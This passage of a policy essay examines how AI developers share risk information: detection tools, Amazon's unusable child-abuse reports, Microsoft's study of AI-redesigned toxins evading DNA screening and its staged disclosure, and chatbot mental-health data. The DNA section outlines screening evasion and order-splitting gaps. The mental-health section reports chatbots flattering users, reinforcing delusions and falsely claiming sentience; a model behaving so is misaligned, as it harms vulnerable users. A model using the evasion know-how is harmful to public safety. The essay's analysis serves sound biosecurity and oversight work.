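California's requirement to offer a free detection tool took effect ten months after Sora's launch. Had it applied in October 2025, a fact-checker could at least have checked a suspicious video with OpenAI's tool. The Act also makes it harder for a company to keep its only reliable detector to itself. A free tool can still give plain answers and slow down users who send thousands of queries, so companies can comply without giving attackers unlimited practice at evading detection.

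The tools are less convenient for a moderator at a large platform. Each one covers a single company's output, so checking a video properly could mean asking ten companies. Using more detectors also produces more false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flag one real file in a thousand, together they will wrongly flag about one in a hundred. A joint service that ran all the detectors in response to one request would save work, but it would still have to control these errors.

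Neither law helps much with a generator whose user has removed the marking. Of the 26 generators in Ding and colleagues' test, 16 were open-source. For these, moderators still depend on classifiers, and therefore on samples. The laws don't require developers to provide samples or warn platforms before a launch, though doing either would take little effort.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect origin data, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). This requirement addresses the failure in the Washington Post's test more directly than another detector would. Until then, developers in California must mark their content, but platforms can still ignore the marks.

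### Amazon's million reports

Moderators and investigators also depend on AI developers to report what they find. In the United States, online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million such reports from Amazon's AI business and could not act on any of them.

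Before training its models on images and videos from the public web, Amazon compared each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse images. It removed every match from the training data and reported it, but the reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. "Our team has been really clear with [Amazon] that those reports are inactionable," Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Bloomberg, in a story published by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

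The lack of web addresses in the reports affected children directly. With an address, NCMEC could have tried to get an image taken down, and the police could have looked for the person who posted it. Other AI developers had sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail to act on.

Amazon said it had obtained the data from outside sources and lacked the details that would make a report useful. It also said it had deliberately set its software to report doubtful matches, which produced many false alarms. NCMEC learned about the false alarms only days before the story came out.

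In April, after Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley demanded an explanation, Amazon (2026) sent him a letter giving the exact total as 1,098,047 reports. Its staff had since reviewed them and found that 99.60% were false alarms. Amazon retracted those and confirmed 4,376 as real.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | Amazon files about 380,000 AI-related reports with hardly any detail |
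| July 2025 | The New York Times publishes NCMEC's totals, and readers take them to mean AI-made images |
| January 2026 | Amazon tells Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-made material |
| April 2026 | Amazon retracts 1,093,671 reports and says it has given NCMEC web addresses for the real cases, where available |
| August 2026 | NCMEC tells the Senate that Amazon's reporting has improved |

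The 99.60% figure makes the software look less accurate than it was. Amazon says it scanned billions of files, so the software wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent file in a thousand. Abuse images were so rare that false alarms still outnumbered real matches by about 250 to 1. Flagging too much made sense for cleaning the training data, since losing a million harmless pictures out of billions hardly matters, but it worked badly for reporting because every false alarm could waste an investigator's time.

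Amazon's explanation for the missing details is less convincing. In January it said it didn't have them, but by April it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed files. NCMEC gave a different account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), saying that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. If so, the details were missing more because Amazon chose not to keep them than because it hid them. A company has good reason not to store illegal images, but it can still store their web addresses.

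Amazon would have been right to keep the list of addresses from the public, since publishing it would be an information hazard that could lead offenders to the material. But that is no reason to withhold the list from NCMEC, whose job is to receive such information in confidence. Commercial secrecy may have played a part, since developers rarely reveal where their training data come from, though Amazon didn't give this as a reason. Amazon already had ties to NCMEC, which it helps to fund, and has a seat on its board.

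The lack of detail also misled people deciding what to do about AI. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from a newly made image to an old one in training data. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made material. For six months, journalists and lawmakers had taken the total as evidence of a surge in such material, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake.

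Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences when it began sending them, and NCMEC had known for about a year that companies used the box in different ways. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its system over several years, but that a better form wouldn't help if companies left out the details. NCMEC had not received the files in question from Amazon.

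Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). These changes came within months of a public inquiry, after NCMEC's private complaints had failed. But the addresses for material that Amazon found in early 2025 arrived about a year late, and some of the pages had probably moved or disappeared by then.

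In January Pfefferkorn took comfort from the idea that reports of AI-made abuse images were rare after all. NCMEC's later breakdown for 2025 is less reassuring. Of the roughly 400,000 AI-related reports that didn't come from Amazon, more than 145,000 are about people using AI to alter or otherwise engage with abuse files. More than 133,000 others, about a third, mention AI but don't contain enough information to show how anyone used it.

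## DNA-synthesis screening and biological risk information

Like content moderators, companies that make DNA to order have to recognise something dangerous that an AI model may have made unfamiliar. A laboratory that wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it, and the company ships the DNA within days. An AI model can design a toxin, but the design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule, so the DNA order is a good place to stop an attack.

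In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that toxins redesigned with AI could get past the checks used by DNA-synthesis companies. They warned the companies in confidence, helped to fix the checks and published their results two years later, except for the riskiest data. Developers of frontier models give health agencies much less detail about what those models can do in biology.

### How a DNA company checks an order

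Proteins are chains of amino acids. The sequence of amino acids determines a protein's shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DNA stores this sequence. When a customer orders DNA, screening software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes with a database of known toxins and pathogens, and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the DNA-synthesis company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

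Companies can't download an official list of dangerous sequences because government lists aren't organised by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries, therefore set out to compile one. A spin-off, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, is continuing that work with outside experts, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

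The software works much like a plagiarism checker, which catches copied text but may miss a thorough paraphrase. The companies had already dealt with a mild form of this problem. Many different DNA sequences encode the same protein, and biologists routinely rewrite the DNA so that a particular organism makes the protein more efficiently. The software can still find the match by comparing the proteins that the sequences encode.

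AI design tools can change a protein's amino-acid sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, told Microsoft Research that, as a result, resemblance to a known threat no longer reliably shows whether a protein is dangerous.

### The Paraphrase study

In 2023, while preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available design tools could disguise a toxin. They generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin and asked Twist and another large DNA maker, Integrated DNA Technologies, to run them through their screening software. Nearly all the versions passed. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that four companies took part in this first test, but Microsoft names only two.

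Wittmann, Horvitz and a larger team then tested four screening tools on many more proteins and published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins), according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

The team used software to predict each variant's shape, then scored the variant on how plausible the prediction was and how closely the shape matched that of the original protein. Variants that did well on both scores were the most likely to work, so the screening tools most needed to catch them. Nobody made any of the variants, so we don't know how many would have been toxic.

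| Variants tested | Flagged before the fix | Flagged after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ricin, in the first test | Almost none | Detectable, but no rate given |
| All variants of the 72 proteins | About 23% by one tool | 72% on average |
| Those most likely to work | Hardly any by some tools | About 97% on average |

*'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025) gives the figures of 23% and 72%. The first describes a single tool and the second is an average, so they don't measure one tool's improvement.

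The two figures for after the fix are also easy to confuse because they cover different sets of variants. If the tools flagged 72% of all 76,000 variants, they missed roughly 21,000, many of which probably wouldn't have worked. The 3% that Science News says the tools still missed is a share of only the variants most likely to work.

Later laboratory work with harmless proteins gives some reassurance about that 3%. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), it suggests that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that keeps its function and differs enough from the original to get past the updated software. Diggans has also said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. The immediate danger therefore seems small, though the design tools are still improving.

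### Who learned of the flaw, and when

The team borrowed its procedure from the coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2023 | Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies test the ricin variants | Microsoft and the companies |
| Soon afterwards | Microsoft shares a paper with trusted contacts | A few more people, including White House biosecurity officials |
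| Within one or two weeks of discovery | Major screening platforms receive a first fix | The makers of the software |
| Until about July 2024 | The team tests and improves the fix on more proteins | The confidential project |
| July 2024 | The industry consortium's members learn of the flaw and the fix | DNA companies worldwide |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preliminary paper without many details | Everyone |
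| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study | Everyone, except for the restricted data |

Wittmann told Microsoft Research that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. This was presumably the first fix, for ricin, because the team still had to find out whether it worked on other proteins. Consortium members outside the project waited about nine months for an explanation, three times the 90 days that software makers traditionally got to fix a flaw before it was made public. The delay probably left those companies less exposed than its length suggests, because a toolmaker can protect its customers by improving its software without telling them all why.

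Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, helped decide who could safely be told about the experiment. The team reasoned that anyone who could repeat it within hours was close enough to the problem to include. The rule made sense because the team couldn't have kept the secret from such people for long, but it didn't test whether they could be trusted.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Horvitz recalls that a biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the flaw the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, met with Horvitz and advised him against distributing the paper. Neither account mentions a health agency. If none was told, that probably did little harm here, since only the software's makers and users could fix the flaw.

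The team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within another two. It then spent at least a year and a half, most of the two years, deciding what to publish and how, according to Wittmann. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave conflicting advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were too serious to share anything. The team withheld some details from the version it submitted to *Science*, but the reviewers asked to see them.

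### Giving out the data in tiers

The team sorted its material by asking how much each item would help an attacker who could already use the same public tools. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with the same question. As a result of this sorting, the team published much more in *Science* than in the preliminary paper. It gave the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, which releases it in three tiers.

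| Tier | What it contains | Why it is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | The rewritten proteins | An attacker would not have to generate them |
| Sequences with test results | Which of the proteins the tools flagged | The results show what the tools miss |
| Software | The complete set of programs for generating variants | An attacker would not have to assemble them |

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the arrangement allows for declassification once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

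Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, told Microsoft Research that most legitimate applicants should be able to get access. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, and they can reply to it. OpenAI offered less than this to the security researchers who failed verification in August 2026.

Still, a private body, IBBIS, decides who may see evidence behind a published scientific claim, and it isn't independent of the study. It employs Alexanian, one of the study's authors, and Microsoft pays for the programme. A scientist who suspects that the results are wrong must ask IBBIS for the data, and the non-disclosure terms may limit what the scientist can publish afterwards. Even if given reasons, a refused applicant can appeal only to IBBIS. An outside appeal panel would help, as would regular figures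 on how many people apply and how many are refused.

Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that federal agencies should instead build the systems that control access to risky biological data, while keeping the data as open as possible. A public agency would answer to lawmakers and courts. But DNA companies operate in many countries, and an American agency could shut out foreign scientists, just as the Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June. IBBIS is better placed to serve companies and scientists across countries. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, sets out two principles, that access should be fair and that riskier tools should have stricter controls.

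### Shorter pieces of DNA

In July 2026, many of the same researchers published a second study, which tested whether the fixed tools could still recognise the rewritten proteins when the DNA arrived in short pieces. They cut up the DNA for 5,505 dangerous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. Two of the four tools reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA) without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, although alternative versions of both did better.

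Wittmann and colleagues scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it lets through, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A tool that checks 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences scores 0.8 if it gets 90 of each right and 0.5 if it gets 75 of each right. The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on 50-nucleotide pieces, so a DNA company's accuracy on pieces that short depends heavily on which tool it uses.

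The study included only variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole sequences. So it shows that cutting up a recognisable sequence doesn't hide it well, but it provides little evidence about the variants that got through screening in 2025.

All the tools still depend on similarity, so they will fail if future models can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Nobody has a replacement ready yet. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Even this may not be enough for very short pieces of DNA without information about the customer and any related orders.

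AI developers could help by watermarking the proteins their tools design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a trial version of such a watermark that Google DeepMind has built. Like image watermarks, it could identify only designs from tools that apply it, and the Paraphrase team used open-source tools.

Screening flaws also tend to affect several tools at once, so telling one maker isn't enough. According to *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements for handling such discoveries and is setting up a permanent working group. This resembles the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues wanted for flaws in AI models.

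### Hiding which suppliers are weak

The 2026 study identifies the tools only by number, so a DNA company can learn that some are much better than others, but not which one to buy. The supplementary data are available only through IBBIS.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants at least 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants disclosures to be vague enough to leave an attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Swire's reasoning supports this vagueness. Unlike someone testing a chatbot's refusals, a DNA customer has to pay, wait and often prove who they are, so an attacker can't easily find the weak supplier by trying them all.

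But the secrecy also protects careless suppliers from losing customers. A government tester could reduce this problem by keeping each company's results confidential and publishing only whether it passed. NIST already has a set of test sequences, which six toolmakers have tried.

A US policy published on 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, and the screening requirement starts at 50 base pairs. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry out its role, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

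The policy doesn't cover purchases made without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close this gap. An open letter in June had already called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). Until screening is compulsory for everyone, the list of approved suppliers could work against Sentinel Bio's aim. Thousands of laboratories need to see the list, so an attacker probably can too, and might start with the companies that aren't on it. Some of those companies may screen well, so the list is at best a rough guide to which suppliers don't.

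Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that someone could also divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. Better software at one company can't solve this unless suppliers share information about suspicious orders. Benchtop machines are another gap. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a laboratory that owns one can make DNA with "no gatekeeper required". The new policy applies only to new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to take back old ones.

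### What system cards tell health agencies

The Paraphrase team showed DNA companies a specific problem and gave them a way to fix it, but a health agency that wants to know how frontier models affect biological risk has to start with system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The cards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and ChatGPT agent, released that July, show what an agency can learn from these reports. The two products were the first for which Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, switched on their stronger biological safeguards.

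| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about biology | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards | OpenAI treated the model as highly capable, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| Main evidence | In a planning exercise, people scored 63% on average with the model and 25% with only the internet | Scores on questions about virology and laboratory problems, some compared with experts' scores |
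| Withheld | The plans people wrote and the details of the marking | Most of the questions and the model's answers |
| What an agency could plan | More general preparedness, since novices may get further than before | Much the same, since practical laboratory knowledge may be less of a barrier |
| What it couldn't plan | Which antidotes, tests or vaccines to put first | The same |

Both companies acted as a precaution, so a health agency can't treat either card as proof that the model would enable an attack. Even the planning exercise, which gives the clearest result, measured how well people could plan on paper, not whether they could carry out the plan.

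Anthropic also tested whether its models could design DNA that would get past screening. It reported that recent models could design pieces that fitted together, or pieces that evaded the screen, but none could reliably do both. The card understandably doesn't name the screening software or describe what the successful designs had in common, though DNA companies would want to know both.

Two government AI institutes, the British AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some models before release, and their staff can discuss dangerous details with developers in confidence. But little is public about what they pass on to health agencies, or whether those agencies have asked for anything specific. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI also test specialised biological design tools. The Paraphrase team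 used tools of this kind, so tests of chatbots alone would miss an important part of the risk.

The clearest public request comes from biosecurity, where Alexanian wants a system that lets AI developers, before they publish a discovery, warn the people who need to respond to it. Diggans would like a study like Paraphrase every six months, because the design tools Paraphrase used were already two years old by October 2025.

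The channels described earlier don't fill the gap, because health agencies aren't members of the Frontier Model Forum and SB 53 doesn't oblige California officials to pass incident reports to a health department.

OpenAI also runs a programme for biologists. Its application form, *Trusted access for biology research*, lists biosecurity work and the development of vaccines, diagnostics and other medical countermeasures among the approved uses. Applicants must confirm that they have misconduct policies and controls against misuse by their own staff. A public-health laboratory that joined could run its own tests, but it would probably be repeating work OpenAI has already done.

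### How much detail an agency needs

Developers have a strong information-hazard argument for keeping biological test results vague. Detailed results would show an attacker which tasks a model can be relied on for and which require help from elsewhere. Developing a vaccine may take years, so a leak could do harm long before health agencies were ready.

That long preparation time is also the best reason to tell agencies early. A health ministry can't decide whether to prioritize stockpiling antidotes, improving laboratory tests or training hospital staff if it knows only that the risk has risen.

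Some preparation doesn't depend on the details, however. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins regards DNA screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. An agency planning this work needs little more than a credible estimate of how fast the danger is growing. It needs specifics mainly for measures against one kind of threat, such as an antidote to a particular toxin.

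The risks also differ greatly between the items that developers withhold. The table gives a rough division.

| Information | Use to a health agency | Use to an attacker | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall score compared with experts' scores | Shows how quickly the risk is changing and supports a budget request | Small | Everyone |
| Broad kind of threat, such as toxins or viruses | Shows which countermeasures to review first | Moderate | Health agencies, in confidence |
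| Stage of the work that has become easier | Shows which suppliers or checks to strengthen | Moderate | Health agencies and the suppliers concerned |
| The model's particular failures | Shows which obstacles remain | Large | A few vetted specialists |
| Test questions and full answers | Little beyond the rows above | Very large | The testers |

Comparisons with experts are the easiest to justify publishing. A score of 60% means little to a health official who doesn't know whether a trained virologist would score 30% or 90%. Data can also persuade people who have heard only general warnings. Alexanian said scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the Paraphrase paper more convincing than earlier work because it contained results.

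The second and third rows would give agencies most of what they need to set priorities. AISI and CAISI could write a short confidential summary for their own countries' health agencies, since they already test some of the models and can check a developer's conclusions. Developers would then not have to vet every agency, and agencies would not have to rely on a company's judgement of what they need to know. Countries without such an institute would still have only the system cards.

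## Chatbot mental-health data and public-health agencies

Health agencies can read system cards to learn about biological risk, but they have less information about whether chatbots are harming users' mental health. AI developers have the conversation records, hospitals and coroners see what happens to users afterwards, and nobody routinely combines these two sources of information.

### OpenAI's estimates

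On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (extreme energy and agitation), suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users at the time and the 1.2 billion that OpenAI gave on 29 September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

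| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users, if the share hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

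The last column is an illustration, not an estimate. OpenAI has changed its models and safeguards since 2025, and people who have started using ChatGPT since then may differ from earlier users.

To get the shares, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each sign, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that small differences in method can change the figures a lot because the signs are so rare. It didn't publish how many conversations it examined or how often its detection was wrong.

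Another classifier, which looked for mental-health conversations in a public collection of chats, caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, according to epocrates. If a detector with the same error rates checked a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) were suicidal, it would find 1,305 of them and wrongly flag 49,925 others. About 97% of its alarms would be false, and about 5% of users would appear suicidal instead of 0.15%. Either OpenAI's detector is far more selective than this, or OpenAI corrected for its errors. Outsiders can't tell which, or how many real cases the detector misses.

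The figures are also easy to misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* added the three groups together and got nearly three million people. But OpenAI had noted that some users show more than one sign, so the total could be as low as 1.2 million. A weekly share doesn't give a yearly total either. The number of people showing suicidal intent over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

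### What health surveillance needs

An agency planning crisis services or deciding whether to warn doctors needs more than one worldwide estimate.

| What surveillance needs | What OpenAI's release offers | What an agency can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | One estimate | Whether the problem is growing |
| Fixed definitions | A warning that later figures may not be comparable | Whether a change is real |
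| Breakdown by age and place | Worldwide totals | Where to add crisis counsellors, and for whom |
| Outcomes | None | How many people recovered, went to hospital or died |
| A comparison group | None | Whether ChatGPT makes people ill or people who are already ill turn to it |

Suppose OpenAI announced next year that the suicide figure had risen from 0.15% to 0.20%. Users might be in more distress, more people in distress might be choosing ChatGPT, or OpenAI might have improved its detector. OpenAI could rule out the last explanation by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations and publishing both results.

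A comparison group is harder to arrange, because people who confide in a chatbot differ from those who don't. A developer could avoid this problem by giving a new model to a random half of its users a few weeks early and comparing the two halves. That would show whether the new model was worse than the old one, but not whether using a chatbot at all is harmful.

### What developers have released since

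OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated its estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new safety features and lawsuits but gives no new figures. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a set of test conversations that the company released in September. The test measures how well models respond to users but doesn't estimate how many users are in trouble.

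On 7 October, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers' conversations paused or ended within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Without a group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. The average does little to identify the small group at risk, but the report shows that OpenAI can break down its data by age.

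The same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents. Its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent account received an alert, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any alert. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how long alerts usually take to arrive.

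The most useful release came through an outside research organisation, Transluce, which in August tested 77 versions of AI models with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used this information to make the simulations more realistic, then published it as a dataset. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for three older models. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't show how often real users come to harm.

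Transluce also published a template of its agreements with the developers. A health agency could adapt the template to request regular figures, rather than draft an agreement from scratch.

### What outside researchers have learned

Without company records, researchers can't agree on how many people use AI for mental-health support. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 3% to 70% of users and puts the figure at about 27%. The low estimate appears to come from Anthropic, which classified 2.9% of 4.5 million Claude conversations as emotional, but this is a share of conversations rather than people. If someone has 99 conversations with Claude about e-mails and one about a panic attack, only 1% of their conversations would count as emotional, though a survey would count them as a person who uses AI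 for mental-health support.

Surveys that verified respondents' identities found that an average of 19% used AI for mental health, compared with 36% in the other online polls. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30–50% of the answers to such polls. In one British survey, 11% of people who used AI for mental-health support said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of all users in a single week who showed signs of illness, whatever the cause.

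*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Raters found signs of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four relatives or friends described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and nobody could verify the accounts, so the study helps describe the harm but can't show how common such cases are or whether chatbots caused them.

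Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and it also gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use could also explain the pattern. The survey's timing could explain it as well, since the survey opened in August and people may have reported whatever was recent. OpenAI could check whether the update contributed by comparing conversations from before and after it, if it still has them. At the time, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

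Other researchers study chat logs that users donate. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant's chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient, and every one had professed romantic love or close friendship. Conversations with such messages ran about twice as long, although people already absorbed in a conversation may also prompt more of them. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories by June. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, says only about 5% of the cases began with someone seeking therapy. If that holds more widely, an agency that monitored only therapy apps would miss most cases.

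### California's SB 243

Two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Its reporting duty is separate from SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. There is no minimum number of users. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, game characters that can't discuss mental health or other subjects outside the game, and simple voice assistants.

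It is less clear whether the definition covers ChatGPT. An industry coalition led by TechNet complained that the draft definition covered general-purpose models, while the legislature's analysis of the draft contrasted ChatGPT with products marketed as companions. The final wording seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, since many people use it for company.

From 1 July 2027, chatbot operators must report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. An earlier draft of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to report much more.

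| Information | July 2025 draft | Law as signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts | Reported | Left out |
| How often the chatbot itself brought up suicide | Reported | Left out |
| How often the operator referred users to a crisis service | Left out | Reported |
| Procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Published online | Published online and reported |
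| Regular outside audits | Required, with a public summary | Left out |

The number of referrals is a poor substitute for the missing counts. A chatbot that shows a hotline number whenever anyone mentions death will generate far more referrals than one that waits for a clear statement of intent, even if their users are equally distressed. One person who sees the notice 20 times adds 20 to the total. An operator that misses most suicidal users will report few referrals, which could be mistaken for a sign that few users are at risk.

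The law also says the report may include "only" the listed items. The office therefore won't learn from it how many users an operator has, how old they are or what happened to them, and the report won't cover psychosis or emotional reliance. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough. But they don't have to report the results.

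TechNet objected that reporting and audits would cost developers of general-purpose models a lot without making users much safer. This objection is more convincing for the audits than for reporting two counts that an operator's software could produce automatically. The state's health department had said its existing staff could collect and publish the draft's data.

### The American system for medical devices

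The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already runs a reporting system for harm from medical devices such as insulin pumps. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must report it within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Patients and doctors can also report voluntarily, and the FDA publishes the reports without patients' names.

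| | FDA device reports | SB 243 reports | OpenAI's 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Crisis referrals | Users showing possible signs of a crisis |
| How often | Within days or weeks of each event | Yearly | Once so far |
| What happened to the person | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Number of people using the product | Usually missing | Left out | Known |

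In the FDA's system, many events go unreported, a report doesn't prove that the device caused the event, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the number of users. OpenAI, by contrast, knows how many people use ChatGPT but rarely what happens to them after a conversation. An agency that received both usage and outcome data could start to connect them.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's system because developers don't sell them as treatment. A similar system for chatbots would also require doctors to notice a possible link between chatbot use and a patient's symptoms. Shaddy Saba, a social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that clinicians who don't ask patients about AI are "flying blind". A hospital could begin by adding one question about chatbot use to its psychiatric admission form.

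### Reasons for caution

Figures on users' distress would hardly help an attacker, so the information-hazard argument for secrecy is weak here. Privacy is a much better reason for caution. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which surveyed 202 people with recent mental-health problems, found that they turned to AI mainly because they feared burdening loved ones, being judged or setting off consequences they couldn't control. If such people thought the state was reading their messages, some would stop confiding in anyone. But an agency needs only totals, and it can protect individuals by combining data from small towns and withholding very small counts.

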